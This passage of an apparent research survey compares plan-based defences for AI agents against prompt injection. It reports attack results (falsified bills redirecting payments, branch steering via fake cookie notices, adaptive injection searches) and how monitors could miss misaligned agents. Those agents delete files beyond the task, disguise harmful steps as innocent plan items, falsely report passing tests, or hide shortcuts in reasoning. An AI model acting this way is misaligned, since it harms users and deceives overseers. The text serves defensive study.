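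| Data flow integrity | Values reach a call only from permitted sources, and secrets go only to permitted destinations | Text in a log file makes the agent put stored credentials in a report to a colleague |
| Judgement integrity | Irrelevant text does not change a decision | Self-praise in a submitted paper makes a reviewing agent more favourable |
| Tool integrity | Each tool does only what it declares | An image generator also copies the user's login keys |

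A declared plan mainly protects instruction integrity, which attack A would violate. Qu and colleagues allow for delegation, so if a user tells the agent to follow a recipe, the recipe's steps count as authorised.

They argue that the four properties together are sufficient because an agent reasons, builds a tool call or runs a tool at each step, and the properties cover every way of corrupting those operations. Attack B is a hard case for this argument because all four properties can hold while the money goes to the wrong account. The user asked for a payment, and the payment tool works as declared. If the plan names the bill as the source of the account number, the number also comes from a permitted source. Judgement integrity concerns only text that would not change a correct reasoner's answer, and a careful person who had only the altered bill would also pay the attacker.

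*MetaPI* describes how false values get past several defences. Marking outside text as data doesn't help, because a false account number is data. MELON reruns the task without the user's request and looks for calls that appear in both runs, but an altered payment may appear only in the original run, because the agent makes it to fulfil the request. DRIFT writes its argument checklists in advance, so it only loosely constrains values the agent discovers during the task.

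### When only the answer changes

In one AgentDojo task, a user asks for a hotel in Paris for under 210 and, if several qualify, the one with the highest rating. Injected text in a listing could change the recommendation without changing any tool call, so a validator placed in front of the tools would not detect the attack.

A planner can protect part of this task by giving less of it to a model. Prices and ratings are numbers, so ordinary code in the plan can discard the expensive hotels and sort the rest, and no wording in a listing affects the result. This works only if the booking site controls the ratings and the user wants nothing that the numbers don't capture. If the user wants a quiet room, for example, a model has to read the reviews. Requiring the model to choose a name from a list would keep it from adding a malicious link, but text in the reviews could still lead it to choose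 the attacker's hotel, which is also on the list.

Developers can test for this weakness by adding irrelevant praise to sample listings and checking whether the recommendation changes. They can't run the same test during real use because nobody has a clean copy of the listing to compare against.

A biased judgement does more damage when an action in the plan depends on it. In another AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to check a hotel's reviews and ratings and reserve a room if the rating is above 4. The plan includes the reservation, so an attacker who can change the agent's conclusion about the rating can trigger the reservation.

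### Steering an agent among declared branches

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) named this kind of attack "branch steering" in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They studied computer-use agents, which read screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard. They adapted CaMeL to these agents by having a quarantined vision model answer the program's queries, such as whether a cookie notice is visible and where to click.

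Since the planner can't see the screen, it has to prepare for many possible states. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while the computer-use plans averaged 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches. Roughly half the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. An injection cannot add an action to such a plan, but false information about the screen can determine which of the planned actions the agent takes.

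In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and clicking it took the agent to a site the attacker controlled. Dismissing cookie notices is routine, so the plan already included the click.

Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code and having an independent model confirm the answer, but attacks got past both safeguards. A checker that looked for a narrow type of fake notice missed other attacks, while a broader one flagged too many harmless pages. Attackers still have limited control. A single false answer can misdirect a routine step, but steering a specific task such as a bank transfer would take several coordinated false answers that fit the plan.

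*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measures how often branch steering works. Its benchmark, STEER-Bench, has 101 tasks in nine areas, from bank transfers to drug doses. Ordinary computer-use agents can run 74 of the benchmark's attack cases. In these cases, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an agent without a fixed plan and 89.5% of the time against Foerster and colleagues' system. Planning first made little difference because these attacks work through data and branches the plan permits.

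### What the origin of a value can settle

Zingrillo and colleagues' own system, COBRA, limits what each branch may do. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy an item if it costs at most $50. COBRA handles the request as follows:

1. The planner writes a program with a branch that depends on the displayed price.
2. Before the agent sees any web page, the planner also specifies which sites, operations and values each branch may use.
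3. The vision model reads the price. It must return a number or report that it cannot see one.
4. Ordinary code selects the branch and combines its limits with those of any branch that contains it.
5. Proxies, which are programs that web requests and tool calls must pass through, block any request that breaks the limits.

The proxies check requests rather than clicks because the same click can open a harmless tab or confirm a transfer. Security-critical values must come from the user or from a source that the plan authorises. If the user hasn't given a value and no authorised source can supply it, COBRA asks the user for it while planning.

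None of STEER-Bench's 199 attack cases succeeded against COBRA, but 87.6% succeeded when Zingrillo and colleagues switched off the protection that each group of cases targeted. When not under attack, COBRA kept 97% of the earlier system's utility. However, the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that moment, so it would not count a harmful action that badly chosen limits allowed. The results are therefore good evidence that COBRA enforces its limits, but weak evidence that the planner chooses the right ones.

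Limits stop more attacks when they distinguish between operations on a site as well as between sites. Of 19 attacks from WASP, the benchmark of comments and upvotes, a list of permitted websites stopped only the five that contacted another site. The other 14 misused an operation on a permitted site, and all of them succeeded. COBRA blocked all 19 once it had a description of each site's operations. Two further WASP attacks depended on the meaning of a permitted comment, which COBRA doesn't check.

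Like the earlier origin checks, COBRA can reject an account number from an unrelated file but cannot confirm that the supplier wrote the one in the bill. If its planner authorises the bill as a source, attack B succeeds. If COBRA prompts the user for the number instead, they might copy the attacker's number from the bill.

Sometimes a request omits a value the check needs. A checkout request may contain item identifiers but not the total, so COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement can show a fake one. Similarly, a call to a malicious tool may not reveal what the tool will do. In 13 of 1,223 cases from MCPTox, a set of attacks through tool descriptions, the legitimate and malicious calls were identical and only the server's hidden behaviour differed.

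COBRA also lowers the task completion rate when the same model fills every role. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 desktop tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8% within COBRA, with up to five attempts at each task.

### An attacker who sees only success or failure

A defence that stops a fixed set of injections may fail once the attacker can revise them. Li and colleagues tested DRIFT with two adaptive attacks that targeted its injection isolator, the model that removes hostile instructions from tool results. A hand-written attack raised the overall success rate from 1.35% to 2.05%, and PAIR, an automated method for improving prompts, raised it by 0.62 percentage points. The hand-written attack did better only in banking, where its success rate rose from 4.86% to 7.64%. Neither attack targeted the argument checklists or the judge that reviews departures from the plan.

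Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to run a broader test in which the attacker has less information. A language model writes an injection, is told only whether it worked and then writes another, for six rounds per target. It isn't told which defence is present or what the user has requested. The search starts from AgentDojo's standard attack and two other published attacks, TopicAttack and RLHammer.

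The study covered ten defences and five main models. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. PIGuard and DataFilter remove suspicious text before the agent reads it, while ROPE restricts where each argument may come from.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Success of standard attack | Success of adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
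| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The December bill shows why text filters became so much less effective against adapted attacks. PIGuard stopped the standard attack by stripping out its commands. An automated search then found what was in effect attack B, a version that looked like an ordinary invoice with the attacker's account as the payee. PIGuard didn't change it, and the agent paid.

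DRIFT was far more resistant, although the adapted attack more than doubled the success rate. On GPT-4o-mini, successful attacks rose from 10 to 25. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 3.9% to 9.0%, and on the other three models it stayed below 3%. Ma and colleagues ran each test once, so these small counts are imprecise. Of the earlier attacks, AgentDojo's standard one succeeded most often against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini, at 2.6%, compared with 1.0% for RLHammer and 0.8% for TopicAttack. More sophisticated wording gave no advantage until the search adapted it to the defended agent.

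In AutoDojo's tests, DRIFT lowered utility on GPT-4o-mini by 18 points, whereas the DRIFT paper reported a loss of about 6. The two papers share authors, so rivalry is an unlikely explanation. The choice of settings may account for part of the gap, because AutoDojo leaves out AgentDojo's workspace setting and DRIFT's largest loss was in travel, where utility fell from 65% to 40%. DRIFT lowered utility by 25 to 30 points on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, utility was slightly higher with DRIFT than without a defence.

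The highest attack success rate against CaMeL was 1.8%, with GPT-5.4-mini. All seven successful attacks were in travel, where one of the attacker's goals is to make the agent recommend a particular hotel. That goal needs no tool call and probably accounts for all seven.

The results for ROPE suggest that checking origins need not reduce utility as much as CaMeL does. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 46.7% of *AgentDyn*'s open-ended tasks with no defence, 43.3% with ROPE and 18.3% with DRIFT. The adapted attack succeeded in 2.9% of cases with ROPE and 7.7% with DRIFT.

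AutoDojo probably understates the danger to plan-based defences. It required newly written attacks, while a real attacker could reuse an old one wherever that worked better. More importantly, it changes an attack's wording but never its goal. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a goal close to the user's intent is the natural way to evade a defence that restricts actions. For example, one AgentDojo goal in banking is to send the attacker a payment that also mentions the user's favourite food, taken from the transaction history. An attacker who wants only the money could leave out the food, so an origin check would have less to detect.

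### How much the request leaves open

Ma and colleagues also sorted user tasks by how much the request leaves to outside content:

- A **fully specified** request states the action and every argument, such as a change of address that includes the new address. Requests that only involve reading also belong here.
- A **parameter-open** request states the action but leaves at least one argument to outside content. Paying the December bill is an example.
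- An **action-open** request leaves the action itself to outside content, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

The table gives the success rate of the adapted attack on GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo.

| Type of request | Attack cases | No defence | PIGuard | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 127 | 32.3% | 17.3% | 3.9% |
| Parameter-open | 238 | 60.5% | 31.1% | 8.0% |
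| Action-open | 24 | 79.2% | 54.2% | 4.2% |

Without a defence, attacks succeeded more often as requests became vaguer, and PIGuard didn't change that pattern. An action-open request gives the agent a reason to follow instructions it finds, and an attacker can write an injection that looks like one more of them.

DRIFT resisted attacks on the vaguest requests, such as handling a to-do list, because the plan often contains only reads, so any payment or message the attacker wants departs from the plan. When the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the plan must include a payment, which the attacker can try to redirect. A read-only plan also stops the agent from taking actions the to-do list legitimately requires, so some of this security comes from leaving the user's task undone.

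DRIFT's AgentDojo result on action-open requests is also fragile, since 4.2% of 24 cases is a single attack. On *AgentDyn*, which has 114 action-open cases, DRIFT with GPT-4o-mini was weakest on vague requests. The adapted attack succeeded in 14.0% of action-open cases, 8.5% of parameter-open cases and 1.8% of fully specified ones, compared with 81.6% of action-open cases when there was no defence. AgentDyn's tasks need more unforeseeable steps, so DRIFT's judge probably had to rule on more departures from the plan. Progent, which lets a language model revise its policy during a task, had a similar weakness. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it let through 5 of AgentDojo's 24 action-open attacks. A nearly empty plan seems to protect vague requests well only if attackers can't get a model to extend it.

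### Fixed rules and language-model judges

An exact comparison of tool names blocks attack A however many versions the attacker tries. To get past this check, the attacker needs either a goal that the plan permits or a flaw in the software. A language-model judge may respond differently to each version, so an attacker can improve their chances by trying more versions or using a better model to write them.

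An independent test from 2026 is consistent with this difference but doesn't settle it. The test used Progent, which enforces its rules with ordinary code, to protect an agent running the small model Qwen2.5-7B on AgentDojo. Progent lowered the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. The test used a single hand-written template and no automated search.

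Defences that rely on a model's behaviour have done worse against determined attackers. An automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) had a 76% success rate against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, even without information about how the defence worked.

Attackers may also be able to read the defence's code. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* used coding assistants such as Claude Code to analyse the code of DRIFT, MELON and a detector called DataSentinel. The assistants found hidden prompts and assumptions, then wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. That is the maximum across the defences, so DRIFT's increase may have been smaller. The result still gives reason to doubt that DRIFT's low attack success rates in AutoDojo would hold against an attacker who had studied the system.

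Better models are also better attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran 16 agents at a time, in eight teams that shared notes and their best attempts. The agents attacked each target model in 100 scenarios, with at most 320 attempts per scenario. The table shows how often they found an injection that worked.

| Target model | Weakest Gemini attacker (3.6 Flash), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 320 attempts |
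|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon appeared invulnerable to attackers less capable than itself. When the attacker was equally capable, its measured resistance depended heavily on the number of attempts. Attackers also did better when they could see the target's private reasoning, which suggests that a defence should not reveal why it rejected a call.

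Kurakin and colleagues switched off all external defences for the Gemini models, so these rates measure how often an injection takes control of a model, not how often it would get past a plan. The attacker's goal was always a call to an unrelated tool, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the agent booked a tutoring session. A plan that listed only the tutoring tools would have blocked every one of these calls, no matter how strong the attacker was.

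A judge that can approve unplanned calls would be more exposed. The strongest attacker was better than the others at making the unrelated call look necessary for the user's task, and DRIFT's judge has to decide whether an unplanned call serves that task. That judge sees only function names, so the attacker has to make the sequence of calls plausible. The judges in PlanGuard and the Cognitive Control Architecture read text that the attacker can influence, so they are easier to persuade.

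An attacker would find it hard to make 320 attempts on a bank customer's assistant, because each attempt needs another bill and the attacker may learn the result only when money arrives. But anyone who can obtain the same model and defence can practise on a private copy, then send the customer a single bill.

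## Whether a plan can expose an agent's own misaligned behaviour

Planning before the agent reads any untrusted text protects the plan from an outside attacker, but not from the agent itself. Any fault in the model is already present when the agent reads the user's request, so the fault can affect the plan as easily as the actions.

In the mimicry attacks Wagner and Soto described, an outsider has to find a harmful sequence of calls that the monitor already accepts. An agent that writes its own plan can make the monitor accept a harmful call by including it in the plan.

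A departure from a self-written plan is also ambiguous evidence. Its weight depends on the ratio

P(departure | misaligned agent) / P(departure | honest agent)

A departure from the plan is evidence of misalignment only if misaligned agents depart more often than honest ones. Honest programming agents often leave their plans, while a misaligned agent that expects someone to compare its actions with its plan has a reason to follow it. Suppose, for illustration, that honest agents depart in 60% of sessions and misaligned ones in 20%. A departure would then cut the odds that the agent is misaligned to a third of what they were.

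A misaligned agent may overstep the user's request while trying to fulfil it, drift away from the task over many steps, or conceal an aim of its own. Only an agent that conceals an aim has a reason to write a misleading plan.

### Following a plan and writing a good one

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models can judge an agent's goal, plan and actions (the "GPA" of the title). The judges read the log of a finished task. The Plan Adherence judge compares the actions with the agent's own stated plan, including any revisions. The Plan Quality judge assesses whether that plan suits the user's goal.

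Suppose an agent plans to read the December bill, pay it and email a copy to an outside address, and then does exactly that. The agent adheres to its plan perfectly, so only the Plan Quality judge has a basis for flagging the behaviour.

The test used 59 logs from a team of research agents, in which human annotators had marked 281 errors.

| | Plan Adherence | Plan Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human scores on a three-point scale | 86.4% | 69.5% |
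| Correlation with human scores | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Marked errors of this kind | 65 | 14 |
| Share of those errors the judge found | 89% | 71% |
| Share of the judge's findings that matched a marked error | 52% | 37% |

The judges were much better at checking whether an agent followed its plan than at checking the plan itself, but catching a misaligned agent that writes its own plan depends more on checking the plan. The Plan Quality figures rest on only 14 errors, and the last row probably understates both judges' performance, because Jia and colleagues noticed errors that the annotators had missed.

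The errors were ordinary failures such as fabricated data and poor tool choices, so the test doesn't show how the judges would handle an agent that planned a harmful step on purpose. Jia and colleagues could not use the plan judges on their other two datasets because neither agent recorded an explicit plan in its log.

### An agent that oversteps

In one example from Ning and colleagues, a user asks an agent to extract the subtitles from a video and save them as a file. The agent does so, checks the new file and then deletes the original video as part of tidying up.

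If an agent extracts the subtitles from a video and then deletes the video to tidy up, a plan it wrote at the start might well expose the deletion, because the agent might not have thought of tidying up until after the extraction. A validator would need to check individual commands, since the agent uses the same tool, a terminal, for both actions. But if the agent considered tidying up part of the job from the beginning, its plan might include "clean up the folder", and the deletion would match the plan.

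A separate model would be less likely to plan the deletion, provided it didn't share the agent's tendencies. A declared plan is therefore better suited to catching overstepping than other kinds of misaligned behaviour. The agent isn't trying to hide anything, and the task often doesn't need the harmful action.

The video deletion is one of the artificial cases in the test set. A language model chose one of 13 types of harm, such as deleting a file or changing network settings, and a point where the agent might plausibly make that mistake. An agent then carried out the harmful action as a separate task. The agent never decided to delete the video during the original task, so the example cannot show whether an agent would have declared the deletion in advance.

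Their detector, DeAction, does not use a declared plan. It compares each proposed action with the user's request in up to two stages:

1. A language model makes a quick check. If the action is clearly a necessary or standard step for the request, the action runs.
2. Otherwise, the model looks for injected instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts its result and decides whether it serves the user's goal.

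DeAction's detector reads a short summary of each earlier step for context. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, DeAction caught 76.8% of the misaligned actions in the test set, and its overall accuracy was 85.9%. Of the actions it flagged, 89.9% were misaligned, compared with 56% to 61% for two earlier methods using the same model. The human labels seem reliable, since the three annotators' agreement score was 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

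DeAction was better at detecting hijacking than at detecting the agent's own faults. It caught 90% of actions that followed an attacker's instructions, 74% of harmful actions that involved no attacker and 68% of irrelevant actions. When it attributed a misaligned action to harmful behaviour by the agent itself, it was right only 41% of the time, so an operator could use such an alarm to stop an action but would have to investigate before blaming the agent.

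The 89.9% figure depends on a test set in which 44% of actions are misaligned. The reported results imply that DeAction flagged about 7% of aligned actions. If 1 action in 100 were misaligned, about 10% of its alarms would be correct. Ning and colleagues also ran DeAction with a faster model on ordinary desktop tasks, where it flagged 15.9% of steps. Task completion changed little because the agent could propose another action after each alarm.

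A declared plan could correct some of DeAction's mistakes. In one failure, a document contained an instruction to open ten terminals to download a dataset. The detector saw this instruction on the screen and treated it as part of the task. A planner that had not seen the document would have had no reason to include ten terminals. But a judge that compares actions with the user's goal can flag a harmful step even if the plan lists it.

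### An agent that drifts

An agent may drift from its original goal through steps that each look reasonable. For example, one asked to fix a single configuration setting might read the related settings, decide they need attention too and end up reorganising the whole system. Jia and colleagues cite a simulation in which every stock-trading agent showed some drift.

If an agent revises its own plan every few steps, the plan can drift along with its behaviour, and its latest action will usually match the latest version. The system therefore has to keep the original plan for comparison. But an honest agent on a long task may also have moved far from its first plan, because that plan was partly guesswork.

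A plan from a separate model gives a starting point that the agent cannot rewrite, but it becomes outdated in the same way. If the planner updates it from the agent's account of its progress, the agent's misunderstanding of the task can enter the new plan.

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, August 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether everything the agent has done so far still amounts to the task the user authorised. Before the agent starts, a language model lists what the task must achieve and what evidence would show that each part is complete. For the bill, the list might be to find the payee and the amount, then obtain confirmation of the payment. The paper specifies that this list is not an execution plan. The list does not prescribe actions, so an agent can take an unexpected route without raising an alarm.

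After each step, a language model fills in a fixed set of fields describing what the agent did. Ordinary code converts these into three deviation scores between 0 and 1. The score *r* measures whether the agent has exceeded its role, *g* whether it has left the user's goal, and *e* whether its actions lack supporting evidence. The code combines the scores at step *t* as

*u*ₜ = *α*ᵣ*r*ₜ + *α*₉*g*ₜ + *α*ₑ*e*ₜ + 0.25*φ*ₜ

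*s*ₜ = *γs*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

The three weights *α* add up to 1. The extra term *φ* is above zero only if all three scores exceed 0.4, so it increases the total when the agent deviates in every respect at once. The running total *s* lets small deviations accumulate, while *γ* makes older ones count for less. If *γ* were 0.9, for example, a constant deviation of 0.1 per step would gradually raise *s* towards 1. The monitor can raise an alarm after one large deviation or many small ones.

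He et al. tested the monitor on 248 runs involving desktop tasks, financial reports and medical records. Of these, 81 began normally and then drifted. The monitor's F1 score combines the share of drifting runs it detected with the share of its alarms that were correct. When GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B filled in the fields, this score was above 93% in all three areas. The monitor raised no alarm on at least 95.8% of ordinary runs.

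A preliminary test on other runs supports judging the run as a whole. The researchers measured how often each method ranked a drifting case above an ordinary one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The best method that examined steps individually scored 73.5%, while the three deviation scores reached 97% to 99% when a model examined the whole run.

The monitor did much worse when an agent only appeared to be working on its task. Such an agent might leave a requirement unmet, rely on weak evidence or continue after it had finished. The median F1 score for these runs was 18.2%, and scores ranged from 0% to 98.4% depending on the model and the type of task. Finishing a desktop task usually changes something visible, so unnecessary actions afterwards are easy to notice. When the task is to read financial reports, an honest agent rechecking a figure looks much like one that is making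 no progress. A plan would not help much here, because a step such as "verify the figures" could describe what either agent is doing.

These results come from constructed runs that averaged 7.9 steps, far fewer than the median of 59 actions in the real coding sessions. He and colleagues also assumed that an attacker was steering the agent. The monitor checks behaviour whatever its cause, so it might detect drift that starts within the agent, but the test did not establish that.

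### An agent that conceals its aim

An agent trying to send the user's bank records elsewhere could write a plan to read a bill, pay it and "back up the documents". The upload would then match the plan, so to catch it, a reviewer would have to notice that paying a bill does not require a backup.

A separate planner would probably leave the upload out of the plan, so a validator could block it. But the agent might still put private information in the payment's reference field, which the planner can't always fill in beforehand. If the planner were a copy of the same model, it might share the concealed aim and include the upload in the plan.

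Jia, Ning, He and their colleagues did not test agents that hid an aim in this way. The closest evidence is about how agents describe their work and how training affects those descriptions.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

A user who wants to know whether an agent followed its plan may read the summary it writes at the end. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether these summaries were closer to what the agent did or to what it had planned. They converted the plan *P*, the log *L* and the final report *R* into sequences of action types and calculated

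Rep = [LCS(*R*, *P*) − LCS(*R*, *L*)] / |*R*|

where LCS is again the length of the longest common subsequence and |*R*| is the number of actions in the report. A positive result means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read the code, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the code but never runs the tests, then reports that it fixed the fault and that all tests pass. The report implies two actions, editing the code and running the tests. Both are in the plan but only the edit is in the log, so the result is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. In a similar real session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, although according to the log it had only searched through the test files.

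Across 2,327 sessions, the median was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. However, the more an agent's actions departed from its plan, the closer its report was to the plan relative to the log (correlation 0.55). The correlation was nearly as strong after the researchers accounted for the lengths of the plan, log and report. Some of it may still come from the method, because a log with few types of action will tend to match both the plan and the report poorly.

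Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich state that this does not show an intention to deceive. A model may simply use its plan as an outline when it writes a summary. Either way, someone who compares only the plan and the report will tend to miss the largest departures. On average, reports referred to only about 9% of the agent's actions. Checking whether an agent followed its plan therefore requires reading the log of tool calls, which is recorded by software and not by the agent.

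### How training can hide the evidence

A plan may also become less informative if developers train a model to produce plans that look acceptable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a related effect in a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. The result came from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so it does not describe Gemini 4 Argon's own behaviour.

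In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. During training, the model's use of shortcut-related terms fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

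In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model continued to discuss shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. At the end of the penalised run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still useful evidence, though less reliable than before.

Developers can apply this kind of pressure by accident. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of its Mythos model's written reasoning to the reward calculation. The pressure may also act indirectly. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that penalising only a model's final answer can make its reasoning less transparent.

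Google's experiment did not involve declared plans, but it is reasonable to infer that its findings apply to them, because a plan is also text that developers may reward or penalise. If they penalise a model whenever its actions depart from its plan, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by writing vaguer plans that cover more actions. If they penalise suspicious steps in the plan, the model can leave those steps out or describe them in harmless terms.

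The effect of training pressure on plans would probably depend on whether software enforces them. A model can leave a harmful step out of an advisory plan and still carry it out. If a validator blocks unlisted actions, the plan has to include a step that covers the harmful action. Training pressure would then be more likely to produce broad, innocent-sounding steps such as "back up the documents". Developers could watch for this by measuring how many actions a model's plans permit before and after training. They could also keep records of departures from the plan out of the reward calculation.

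### What commitment still adds

An enforced plan can restrict a misaligned agent even if the agent wrote the plan, because the agent has to choose its actions before it knows what opportunities it will find. Suppose the banking assistant comes across a password reset code while paying the bill. If its plan lists only the file reader and the payment tool, it cannot use the code to change the password. To be able to do that, it would have had to list the password tool in a plan for paying a bill, where a reviewer could question it.

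The agent must therefore choose between a narrow plan, which means giving up opportunities, and a broad one, which may attract attention. How much this restricts the agent depends on its tools. A banking assistant with 11 specific tools gives up a lot by planning to use only two of them, while a coding agent whose plan includes a terminal gives up very little.

A plan can also help someone investigate an incident. If the agent deletes a video after planning only to extract the subtitles, an investigator can see from the plan that the agent hadn't declared the deletion. This doesn't prove bad intent, since an honest agent may also decide late to tidy up. But with a validator in place, the log would show that the agent attempted an unlisted deletion, and the investigator could look for similar attempts in other sessions.

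The agent's written reasoning may reveal more than its plan. *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o, when it read the reasoning of OpenAI's stronger o3-mini, could be far more effective at detecting shortcuts in programming tasks than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. A plan is shorter and written for someone else to read, so it will often leave out the reason for a step. An investigator with both the plan and the reasoning could check whether the reasoning explains why a bill payment needs a backup.

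An operator could also compare many plans for similar requests. If an agent repeatedly adds an upload to plans for paying bills, while a separate model never does, the pattern deserves attention even if each plan looks harmless. Wang's comparisons between models showed that planners also differ for innocent reasons. A difference between two plans is therefore weak evidence unless it recurs and gives the agent access to something the task doesn't need.

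A careful misaligned agent could avoid that pattern by planning narrowly for simple requests and waiting for a request that justifies a broad plan. For example, an honest agent asked to reorganise all of a user's files has good reasons to read, move and delete almost anything. A misaligned agent can declare the same plan, which restricts it very little and gives a reviewer few unusual steps to question.
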